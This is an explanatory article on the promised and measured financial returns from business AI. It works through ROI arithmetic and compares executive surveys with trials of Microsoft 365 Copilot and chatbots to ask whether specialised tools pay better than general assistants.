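# Promised and measured returns from AI in business, and the case for specialised tools

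## Kinds of AI that firms buy and how a return is measured

Return on investment (ROI) is a company's gain from spending money, relative to the amount spent. For artificial intelligence (AI), it compares the extra revenue and savings from a system with the cost of buying, installing and running it. Banks and retailers were already using software that learns from data when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Many firms then turned to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request and usually runs on a large language model.

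AI use has spread faster than profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten reported that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a common measure of operating profit. One frequent explanation is that firms have bought general tools where single-task tools would have paid better. Judging that claim requires knowing what firms buy and what counts as a return.

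### Four kinds of business AI

Rule-based automation is software that follows explicit instructions written by people. It contains no learned model, so by a strict definition it is not AI, but firms can use it for the same office work. It is usually sold as robotic process automation, a name that Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) point out wrongly suggests physical robots. The "robots" are programs that do service tasks people used to do. The phone company Telefónica O2, one of the heavy users in their research, had automated over 35% of its transactions.

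Predictive AI is machine learning trained to output a forecast, a score or a classification. MIT Sloan's *Machine learning and generative AI* explains that the program learns from examples rather than following steps written out by programmers. A bank might supply millions of past card payments, each marked genuine or fraudulent, and get a model that estimates the probability that each new payment is fraudulent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI* lists other common uses, such as forecasting demand for a product or the risk that a borrower will default. Predictive systems are easier to evaluate than systems that write prose, because their output is a number or a choice from a fixed set of categories, which a firm can later compare with what happened.

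A general assistant is a generative AI system sold for use on any office task. A typical product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. A company pays for a licence for each employee, who might use it to summarise a meeting and draft the follow-up email. Part of the appeal is that the buyer does not have to say in advance which task should improve, but this also leaves the buyer without an obvious thing to measure.

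An AI agent is a system, built on a generative model, that plans and carries out several steps by itself. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work on complex goals over longer periods, a distinction missing from much business writing. Coding agents, which write and change software, are the clearest commercial example. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such agents.

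These categories describe technology and give little indication of how narrowly a firm applies it. "Specialised" can mean a model trained for one field, a product made for one profession, or any AI that a firm uses for a single defined job. O2's software robots are specialised in the last sense.

### The formula and what goes into it

The formula is short:

ROI = (benefit − cost) / cost

An ROI of zero means that the firm got back exactly what it spent, and an ROI of minus 33% means that it lost a third of what it spent. Because ROI is a ratio, a very high figure can describe a small sum. *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, from the trade network SSON, put O2's three-year return at between 650% and 800%, with net benefits of £950,000. These figures imply a cost of only about £120,000 to £150,000.

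The benefit in the formula is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the investment. Nobody can observe the second of these, called the counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it. The easiest way is to compare results before and after the purchase. The UK government's manual *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates this a weak estimate, since other things may have changed in the meantime.

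The return on a new fraud-detection process is the amount it recovers beyond what the old process would have recovered in the same period. In *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury credited a new process using predictive AI with recovering over $375 million in fiscal year 2023. It also reported that cheque fraud had risen 385% nationwide since the pandemic. With that much more fraud to catch, the old process might also have recovered more than before, so the return can't be calculated from the total alone.

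A better test is fairly easy with software, because a firm can control who gets access and when. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends that evaluators first consider a randomised trial. They can give the tool to a random half of the staff, give everyone access but stagger the start dates at random, or leave access open to all and randomise only the training and encouragement. If the tool is already in use, they can compare how results changed over time in a group that has it and a similar group that does not. These methods all work better if someone recorded a baseline of the work before the tool was introduced.

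Cost is easier to observe than benefit, but firms can still undercount it because the licence is the only visible part. Forrester (2025), a research and consulting firm, modelled the cost of Copilot in a study that Microsoft commissioned. It interviewed 16 decision-makers at 12 organisations, surveyed 367 other people with experience of the product, and used the answers to model a hypothetical company of 25,000 employees. Licences at $30 per user per month made up about a third of the total cost over three years. Integration, support and management made up another quarter. The largest item, at about 40%, was the working time staff spent learning the tool, with ten hours of formal training for each new user and six hours a year of informal practice for everyone.

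That model has no separate lines for two further costs, verification and usage charges. Verification is the time people spend checking an AI's output before they use it. Usage charges arise because suppliers of agents and of direct access to models often bill by the token, a small unit of text, so the bill grows with the work done. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, prices per token have fallen, but firms' use of tokens has risen faster. About one in five respondents reported that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

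The time horizon can change the measured return as much as either of these. Forrester's imaginary company spends $1.9 million before any benefit arrives, then widens the rollout from 3,000 users to 10,000. Its three-year ROI is 116%, after Forrester discounts future sums by 10% a year because later money is worth less. Calculated from the same figures, the ROI for the start-up spending and first year alone is about 8% before discounting. More than half of the benefits fall in the third year, the year a buyer knows least about.

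### From a faster task to profit

Most claims about generative AI start with time saved on a task. That saving raises profit only if it leads to more output per worker, then more output for the firm, and then money the firm keeps. Some of the gain can be lost at each step.

A worker who finishes early may not do more work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half saved almost no time. Users also rated their current volume of output against a level of 100 before they had the tool. Time saved had almost no correlation with the change in output (0.008). Some of the freed time went into leisure at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time.

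The near-zero correlation, which is based on workers' own estimates, means that people who saved more time did not report larger increases in output than people who saved less. Output may still have risen overall, but the result is still a problem for any business case that multiplies hours saved by an hourly wage. Suh and Oh suggest that salaried staff with fixed quotas have little reason to produce more, and that prompting, checking and coordination can use up the gain on some tasks. A few tasks, including handling customer complaints, took longer with AI.

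A firm may not produce more even when its individual employees do. If a marketing team drafts twice as many advertisements but the legal department can still approve only ten a week, the company publishes ten. Demand can also limit output, since faster invoicing does not bring in more customers to invoice.

The last step is turning output into profit. Salaries are the main cost of office work, and they do not fall just because a report takes less time to write. To increase profit, the firm has to sell more or spend less on staff, overtime, contractors or new hires. In the McKinsey survey, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, while two-thirds reported little or no change.

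If every firm in an industry can buy the same tool, competition may then lower prices until customers have most of the remaining benefit. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity without Profit?*, found a similar pattern in data on computer spending by 370 large firms. They concluded that information technology had raised productivity and created substantial value for consumers without producing unusually high profits. They saw no contradiction, because productivity, profit and value to consumers are separate quantities. The result is thirty years old and concerns computers in general, so it does not predict what AI will do to margins, but it does mean that flat profits are poor evidence that a technology is useless.

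### Pass-through: a worked example

Pass-through is the share of the value of saved time that becomes extra output, extra revenue or lower costs. It reduces much of the chain to one number, and small changes in that number can turn a good purchase into a bad one. The following example uses an invented firm.

The firm has 1,000 staff who cost $80,000 each, so its payroll is $80 million. It buys each of them a general assistant at $30 a month, which comes to $360,000 a year for the whole firm. This price is realistic because it matches the list price in Forrester's study, and Microsoft (2026) left standalone Copilot licences out of its price rises that July. The assistant saves 3% of working time, which is nominally worth $2.4 million a year at the staff's rate of pay.

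If 10% of that value passes through, the benefit is $240,000 and the ROI is minus 33%. If 50% passes through, the benefit is $1.2 million and the ROI is 233%. The firm breaks even at 15%, where the benefit equals the $360,000 it spent on licences.

The firm also pays for training, integration and support. Under Forrester's training assumptions, each employee spends 16 hours learning the tool in the first year, which costs the firm about $615,000 in pay. In later years, each employee spends only six hours on practice. Integration and support add $225,000 a year, which is close to the average in Forrester's model when calculated per user.

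| Costs counted | Total cost | ROI at 10% pass-through | ROI at 50% pass-through | Break-even pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, first year | $360,000 | −33% | +233% | 15% |
| Licences and training, first year | $975,000 | −75% | +23% | 41% |
| Licences, training and integration, first year | $1,200,000 | −80% | 0% | 50% |
| All of these, over three years | $2,832,000 | −75% | +27% | 39% |

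Counting all the costs more than triples the first-year break-even point, and a longer horizon reverses only part of that increase. The table may slightly overstate costs, since it charges training hours at full pay although some training fills slack time. In other respects it understates the break-even point. It assumes that everyone with a licence uses the assistant; if half the staff ignore it, the licence-only break-even doubles from 15% to 30%. If checking takes up a third of the time saved, that break-even rises from 15% to 22.5%.

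Pass-through can also exceed 100%, because an hour that a good salesperson spends with a customer may bring in far more than an hour's pay. Some benefits, such as fewer errors, do not come from saved time.

Forrester took the hours saved from its interviews and survey, but it set pass-through, which it calls "productivity recapture", at 50%, a standard value in its method. Lowering pass-through to 10% reduces the ROI in Forrester's model from 116% to about 22%. The ROI stays positive because roughly 40% of the original benefits come from additional sales, an estimate based on Copilot users' own reports.

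### Five claims about success

Executives and vendors describe successful AI projects in several ways that are easy to confuse. "Employees save time" is a claim about tasks. It may be based on a timed trial, but often it is based only on the employees' own estimates, and it does not show whether the time savings pass through to the firm's results.

A successful pilot means that a limited group got good results for a limited period. Under the UK guidance, evaluators should ask whether such results will hold at a larger scale and last as the systems and their users' habits change. They often may not. The research institute of IBM, which sells AI, reported that high returns from small generative AI pilots fell to more modest levels as companies extended the pilots across the business.

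A project that has "reached production" is in regular use for real work, but it can still lose money. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of AI-using organisations in the McKinsey survey that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, while the share of respondents reporting any effect on EBIT hardly changed.

ROI tests whether a project paid back, meaning that its benefits, compared with what would have happened without it, exceeded its full cost by a stated date. Whether company profit rose is a separate question. A project can earn a high return and still not show up in the accounts, as O2's £950,000 would not at a national phone company. Profit can also rise in a good year for reasons unrelated to AI, or stay level while the investment pays back, if the firm would otherwise have lost business to competitors that had bought the same tools.

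## What surveys of firms find about returns

Few companies publish what a particular AI system cost and earned, so most of the evidence on returns comes from asking managers. Depending on the survey, the share of organisations that benefit financially from AI ranges from 5% to 74%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions, since some researchers ask about sales per employee, others about profit or costs, and others simply whether the investment has paid off. Several also count both old fraud-detection models and new chatbots as "AI". None of the main surveys was designed to compare specialised tools with general ones, although two contain some evidence on specialised products and single-job deployments, but not on specialised models.

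### Sales per employee in four countries

The survey with the most careful sampling found some of the smallest effects. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They used four existing business panels, three run by central banks and one by Macquarie University in Sydney. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found impostor rates as high as 80% in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups. Any poll of business leaders risks the same problem.

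On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI. Text generation with language models was the most common use, at 41%, while about 30% used machine learning to process data. The results therefore cover predictive and generative AI together.

Each executive estimated how AI had affected the firm's productivity, meaning its sales per employee, over the past three years. The options were a gain or loss of more than 5%, a gain or loss of less than 5%, or no effect. Executives at 89% of firms reported no effect. The researchers counted each large effect as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years. For a firm with $100 million in annual sales and a constant workforce, that would be $290,000 a year in extra sales, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

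The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. But even if every firm that reported an effect uses AI, about 84% of users would still have seen no effect.

A firm would be correct to answer "no effect" if its staff save time but sales and headcount stay the same, or if AI only reduces its spending on outside suppliers. The question also excludes what the firm spent on AI, so a firm could report a gain and still have lost money on it.

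The same executives expected much more from the next three years. On average, they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4%, or a little under half a percent a year. Americans expected 2.3%, the British 1.9%, and Germans and Australians 0.9% each. Even so, 60% of firms expected no effect.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that these forecasts deserve some trust, because executives on the panels have predicted their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead with good accuracy. That record counts in the forecasts' favour, but executives can learn from a bad sales forecast because they later see the actual figure. They can't correct their AI forecasts in the same way, because nobody sees how much of those sales AI caused. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also reports that American workers expected a gain of only 0.9%, compared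 with the 2.3% that American executives expected.

Managers' forecasts about AI have been poor where someone has checked them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked again in 2026, less than half that share reported a reduction. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both times, so a change in who responded does not explain it. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the coming year. Job cuts are not a measure of productivity, but managers expected AI to change their organisations faster than it did, and the same kind of mistake could inflate the 1.4% productivity forecast. The four panels are due to repeat their AI questions twice a year from 2026, so researchers will eventually be able to test that forecast properly.

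### Reported and implied gains

Executives give quite different answers about AI and productivity depending on how they are asked. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the difference by asking the same people in two ways. They surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. The median firm had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

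The executives first stated how much AI had changed output per worker at their firm in 2025, which is the reported gain. They separately stated how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and employment, and the researchers used those two answers to calculate an implied gain.

The calculation starts from the definition of labour productivity as revenue, Y, divided by the number of employees, L. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms:

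ln(Y/L) = ln Y − ln L

The same holds for changes over a year, so if Δ stands for the change due to AI:

Δ ln(Y/L) = Δ ln Y − Δ ln L

For small changes, a difference in logarithms is almost the same as a percentage change. The implied gain is therefore the revenue growth that the executive attributes to AI minus the employment growth they attribute to it. If AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced employment by 0.5%, the implied gain is about 1.5%.

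| Average gain in labour productivity from AI | Reported | Implied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.2 points |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.2 points |

The executives' direct estimate for 2025 was three times what their own figures for revenue and staff implied. They chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers used the midpoints, but a gap remains when the ends of each range are used instead.

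Baslandze and colleagues think the difference comes mostly from timing and from what executives mean by productivity. Better service or a faster decision may take a year to bring in revenue, and some improvements in quality may never show up in the sales figures as they stand. They compare this to the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They also point out that the reported gain for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026 in each of the four sectors they studied, which is consistent with improvements taking a year to raise revenue.

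That match suggests a delayed benefit, but the evidence is limited because the 2026 figure is a forecast made by the same executives in the same questionnaire. Executives who overrate what AI did last year will probably also overrate what it will do for revenue next year, and the two figures would then match even without a delayed benefit.

The obvious alternative is that finance chiefs overestimate the gains. They see staff produce drafts in minutes, and they may have approved the budget for the tool. They can't as easily see the time staff spend checking the drafts, or the saved time that goes unused. Suh and Oh's Korean survey showed that saved time can be only loosely connected to output.

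The four-country survey gives the authors' view some support. American executives in that survey put the gain in sales per employee at under 0.3% over three years, while Baslandze's respondents put the gain in output per worker at 1.8% in a single year. The samples and answer ranges differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that executives do distinguish output per worker from sales per worker. They may be right that their staff get more done and still be wrong that higher sales will follow. Asking the same firms about 2026 once the year is over would help show whether the sales gains are delayed or overestimated. An implied gain near 1.8% would point to delay, while one still near 0.6%, with reported gains still rising, would point to overestimation.

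At least three-quarters of firms had an implied gain of zero or less in 2025, so the 0.6% average gain comes from a minority of them. One reason is that the median firm spent only about $2,000 on AI that year, too little for even an excellent ROI to show up in its revenue. It expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. Among firms that had invested, the average implied gain ranged from 0.8% to 1.5% depending on the sector, though firms that invest early may differ from the rest in other ways.

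Baslandze and colleagues also asked whether the implied gains came from giving workers more equipment. They used a standard formula from growth accounting:

Δ ln(Y/L) = α Δ ln(K/L) + Δ ln A

K is capital, such as computers and other long-lived assets, and α is the share of income that goes to capital, set between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the sector. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. The first term, which measures the contribution of more capital per worker, accounted for only about 15% of the gain, and the rest was growth in A.

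A gain in this kind of TFP isn't purely a gain in efficiency, or a return net of cost. Firms record AI subscriptions as running expenses, so most of what they spend on AI never enters K. Output is also measured as revenue, which rises if a firm merely charges more. It may be more useful for a buyer to know which firms had the gains. They were most strongly associated with firms that invested in AI to develop new products or to reach and serve customers better, and less so with firms trying to cut costs.

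### Effects on profit, revenue and costs

The large consultancies ask about money more directly, and more of their respondents report a benefit. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had some effect on EBIT. They include the "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and described the value gained from it as "significant". This group made up 6% of all respondents, the same share as a year earlier.

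Both figures depend on how well respondents know their employer's accounts. McKinsey surveyed people at all levels, and of those who answered a question about their own use of AI, more than a quarter were middle managers or staff with no managerial role. These respondents are well placed to judge whether AI helps them work, but few would know what caused a change in their employer's EBIT.

Even respondents who saw no effect on EBIT reported financial gains in particular departments. About four in ten respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had reduced costs there, usually by 10% or less. Respondents most often reported extra revenue in marketing and sales.

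High performers were more likely than other respondents to say their organisation was scaling specialised AI tools (44% against 24%), but they were also more likely to say it was scaling chatbots (77% against 45%). The ratios are similar, at 1.8 for specialised tools and 1.7 for chatbots, so the survey gives no sign that specialised products set the successful organisations apart. Only 92 respondents were in the high-performing group, and the survey can't show that any tool caused the profit.

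PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed a more senior group, 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories, between late September and early November 2025. Asked about AI's impact over the previous 12 months, 30% said it had raised revenue and 26% said it had lowered costs. 12% reported both, and 56% reported neither.

AI had raised costs at 22% of companies and lowered them at 26%, figures that news reports tend to leave out. More than half of the companies with higher costs, or roughly one in eight of all those surveyed, had not yet seen any change in revenue. Some of these companies may be in the early, expensive phase of a good investment.

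Other consultancies' results fall in a similar range. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares several of them. Deloitte found that 40% of companies had cut costs with AI and 20% had raised revenue. In a survey by Boston Consulting Group, 40% were getting material value from AI, but most of the applications respondents named were predictive, so those returns should not be credited to the generative tools that companies have been buying since 2022.

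PwC surveyed 351 of the same chief executives again in May and June 2026. In *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026), 18% reported lower costs, 4% higher revenue and 9% both. The full survey had found 13%, 8% and 12%, using what appears to be the same classification. The total hardly changed, and the mix shifted towards cost savings, although a shift of a few points could be due to chance with so few respondents.

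About half of the chief executives (51%) changed category in eight months, moving between a positive effect, no effect and a negative one. PwC takes this as a sign that AI's benefits are shifting from company to company. That may be true of some, but profits from a well-functioning system should not come and go that fast at half of all companies. Another likely cause is that chief executives have only a rough idea of how AI affects their finances and answer a little differently each time. If so, a single company's answer is weak evidence of AI's effect there, even when the total stays steady.

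### The claim that 95% get no return

The best-known figure on AI returns comes from a much smaller study, *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA released in July 2025. Project NANDA is an MIT initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report's summary states that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI.

As the 95% figure spread, writers applied it to three different groups. Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, an article for Fortune, that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing. In a second Fortune article (2025), the figure was the share of organisations reporting no impact on profit and loss from their formal AI investments. Schatsky applied it to the companies that had invested. The original report's data fit none of these versions well.

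The research ran from January to June 2025. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They then estimated how many organisations had got through each stage of adoption, separately for two kinds of tool:

| Stage reached, as a share of organisations | General-purpose language models | Embedded or task-specific generative AI |
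|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 5% in the right-hand column is the share of all organisations that had successfully implemented a task-specific tool, which here covers both specialised products and AI built into a particular workflow. Most of the other 95% had not failed, because 80% of all organisations had never run a pilot. Of those that had, one in four succeeded. Their 75% failure rate is still bad, but it is lower than 95%. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, four out of five organisations that ran a pilot went on to implement the tool.

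In the table, the narrow tools were the ones that stalled. This appears to be evidence against replacing general chatbots with narrower tools, although people often cite the 95% to argue that companies should do so.

The table is mainly about adoption, however, and doesn't show that chatbots bring higher returns. A task-specific tool counted as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or on profit and loss. The report gives no equivalent test for chatbots, which may have counted as implemented once staff were using them. Challapally and colleagues thought that chatbots mainly helped individuals and did little for company profit. Giving people a chatbot is also easier than connecting a new system to a company's data and processes, so task-specific projects would stall more often even if the ones that survived earned more.

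The evidence has other weaknesses. People who attend industry conferences and agree to answer questions there are not a random sample of businesses. If the 5% is based on the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. The report describes its figures as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews rather than official company reporting. It measured returns six months after a pilot, long before most of the benefits in Forrester's model of Copilot arrive.

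According to Fortune's account of the report, workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without the IT department's approval, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. Any gains from this informal use were not returns on a formal investment.

The authors also had an interest in the remedy they proposed. They blamed the failures largely on tools that do not remember or learn from feedback, and recommended agents that do, which are close to the technology Project NANDA works on. Their diagnosis may still be right, since integrating AI into real work is difficult and the other surveys also find that large financial gains are rare. But the 95% figure is not a failure rate for AI projects.

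### The claim that 74% get a positive return

Three months later, a survey from another well-known university appeared to show the opposite. Wharton Human-AI Research, a research centre at the Wharton School, and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, published *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), the third report in an annual series. It covers only generative AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, the respondents were more than 800 senior leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees and at least $50 million in revenue.

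Schatsky reports that 74% of them described their return on generative AI as positive, including 35% who called it significantly positive. At companies with revenue of $2 billion or more, the figures were 57% and 26%. The survey does not show why. Very large companies may find it harder to turn individual gains into company results, or they may measure returns more strictly.

In its press release, Wharton Human-AI Research presented the results as a sign that companies had moved from experiments to measurable outcomes, and noted that nearly three-quarters of leaders said they tracked ROI in a structured way. But Stefano Puntoni, one of the study's authors, wrote in an email to Schatsky in February 2026 that the ROI data are "best seen as reflecting the 'vibe'" and are probably closer to what people think and feel than to an objective financial measure.

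That unusually frank comment fits the results of the other surveys. A respondent can report a positive return without calculating one, and a company that "tracks ROI" may be tracking how many people log in. Of these leaders, 82% used generative AI at least weekly, so they were probably judging it partly by how useful they found it themselves. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and more than a quarter did not use it at all.

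The 74% is still good evidence that large American companies were satisfied buyers in 2025. Managers who feel that a tool is worth the money will renew it, and their impression may reflect better quality or faster work that a crude financial measure would miss. But the figure is almost certainly too high as an estimate of how many companies would pass the ROI test, with full costs and a credible comparison.

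### How the results can all be true

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of survey question alone can change a firm's answer. The company has 500 employees, sales of $100 million and an EBIT of $10 million. It spends $200,000 on AI to do translation work it used to send to an agency, and saves $300,000 in fees. Its sales and headcount stay the same.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Headline result | The invented company's answer |
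|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Change in sales per employee over three years | 89% no effect | No effect |
| Baslandze and colleagues, implied gain | Change in revenue minus change in employment, 2025 | 0.6% on average | Zero |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any contribution to EBIT | 37% yes | Yes, but far from a high performer |
| PwC | Change in revenue and costs over 12 months | 44% at least one benefit | Lower costs |
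| Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective | Return on generative AI | 74% positive | Positive, with an ROI of 50% |

Every answer in the last column is correct. The company made a good purchase that added $100,000 to profit, or 1% of EBIT, yet two of the five surveys would record nothing. The economists' low numbers show that AI had not yet changed sales or staffing much at the typical firm, but for the same reason they do not prove that AI projects lose money. The lack of change matters a great deal for forecasts of economic growth, but less for a manager deciding whether to renew a translation tool.

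The results also depend on which firms answer. Yotzov and colleagues sampled firms of all sizes, including those that don't use AI, while the Wharton survey covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees. Consultancies that sell AI advice choose what to ask and what to put in the headline, and both PwC and McKinsey follow their modest findings with recommendations for larger programmes of change.

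These differences explain a good part of the gap between 11% and 74%, but probably not all of it. Some respondents are probably wrong about their own companies, however the question is worded. All of these surveys rely on respondents' guesses about what would have happened without AI. Those guesses seem rough, since half of the chief executives in PwC's survey changed their answer within eight months, and the finance chiefs' two estimates differed by a factor of three. The four-country survey is the best available source for the size of the effect on a typical firm, because of its sampling and because it tied the question to a quantity that finance staff already track. It found an average gain of about a tenth of a percent a year.

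## What trials of general assistants and coding tools measured

Other researchers have used trials and company records to study workers directly, with both general assistants and coding tools, instead of asking managers to estimate what AI did for their firms. A coding tool is specialised because it serves one profession, but programmers can use it for almost any task in their work, so its benefits are about as hard to measure as those of an office chatbot.

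Most of these studies found that people saved time or did more of some activity. Only a few checked whether this led to more finished work, and none measured an effect on profit.

### Copilot at 66 large firms

The best evidence on office assistants comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. A random half received a Copilot licence for six months, and the researchers compared the two halves using activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word rather than workers' recollections.

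The clearest change was in email. Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on it. A Copilot licence cut that by 1.3 hours, or about 3% of a 40-hour week. This average includes many people who rarely used the tool. Licence holders used it in only 41% of weeks, and one in ten never used it. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimated a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31% of email time. They based this estimate on the random assignment, because comparing frequent users directly with everyone else would also have captured other differences between the two groups.

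Regular users replied to about as many email threads as before, so they seem to have done the same correspondence in less time. The measured saving may be a little too high, because an email session in the logs ends only when the worker goes 15 minutes without opening another message. Someone who began reading email in fewer batches would therefore also appear to save time.

Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in Teams. Output also changed little. Workers completed about 0.76 documents a week before the trial, and the licence raised that by 0.03, too little to distinguish from zero. However, they finished co-authored documents sooner, by about three days, or 25%, among regular users. More than half of the participants rarely used Word, so the document results are imprecise.

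Dillon and colleagues think the pattern arose because workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but need colleagues to change too if they are to shorten meetings or divide writing work differently. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that the average for meetings masked increases at some firms and decreases at others. Workers with Copilot spent 26 minutes more in meetings each week at six firms, and 25 minutes less at the firms with significant decreases. A firm's earlier use of meetings did little to predict whether meeting time would rise or fall.

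The logs show how long people spent in each program, but not what they wrote or how good it was. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free blocks of at least 30 minutes, but how they used that time is unknown. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the licences paid for themselves. It also tested Copilot in its first year, when few employees had it, so its results are a poor guide to what a firm-wide rollout would achieve in 2026.

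### Twenty-six minutes a day in the British civil service

The British government ran a larger trial a year later and measured it less rigorously. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies received licences from late September to the end of December 2024. The main reported saving was 26 minutes per person per day, or 13 working days a year.

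That figure comes from a survey that 7,115 users answered near the end of the trial. They chose from bands ranging from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group. People who liked the tool may also have been more willing to answer, and 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without it.

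The civil servants' saving of 26 minutes a day is plausible. In the Microsoft trial, the drop in email time alone works out at about 16 minutes a day for everyone with a licence and 43 minutes for regular users. It is less clear what the civil servants did with the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, looked into that in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It covered 1,000 licences over the same three months, about 70% of them for volunteers and the rest for randomly selected staff. Participants kept a diary for a week in November, listing each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted the time as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot, a sensible correction that most surveys omit.

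The diaries still showed small savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. Making slides took about seven minutes less, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The department found no evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. It also interviewed colleagues without licences as a control group, and they had not noticed any improvement in the work of licence holders.

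The evaluation is too weak to prove that Copilot does not work, although some press coverage treated it as proof. Only 32% of participants returned a diary, the control group interviews involved six people, and the department had no measure of its output before and after, so the evaluation could easily have missed a gain of a few percent. Still, the 26-minute figure is of little use to a finance director, because a department in the same trial looked for the resulting output and could not find it.

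A third evaluation came closer to a proper comparison because it surveyed non-users as well as users. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users from a trial that ran between October 2024 and March 2025. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. However, the department did not allocate licences at random or survey anyone before the trial, so users may already have rated their work more highly.

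### Danish pay and hours

If chatbots make workers much more productive, the effect might appear in pay or paid hours. Denmark is a good place to look because researchers there can link survey answers to official payroll records. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers.

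Users reported that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their working hours on average. That is close to the Korean figure of 3.8% and far below the gains of 15% or more in some trials on narrower work such as customer support.

In their revised paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used payroll data to compare chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots with similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. They found no difference in how the two groups' pay changed from November 2022 to December 2024, and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved over an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours or wage bills either. The encouraged users earned about 9% more than the comparison group, but they had already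 earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

The 2025 version of the paper also estimated that 3% to 7% of workers' time savings passed through to their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers how much, if at all, chatbots had affected their earnings, then compared the answers with the time each reported saving. For someone who earns $80,000 and saves 3% of their time, nominally worth $2,400 a year, that would mean a raise of $72 to $168. Humlum and Vestergaard advise caution about the exact rates because the payroll records were not precise enough to confirm them, and the 2026 revision leaves the rates out of its main text.

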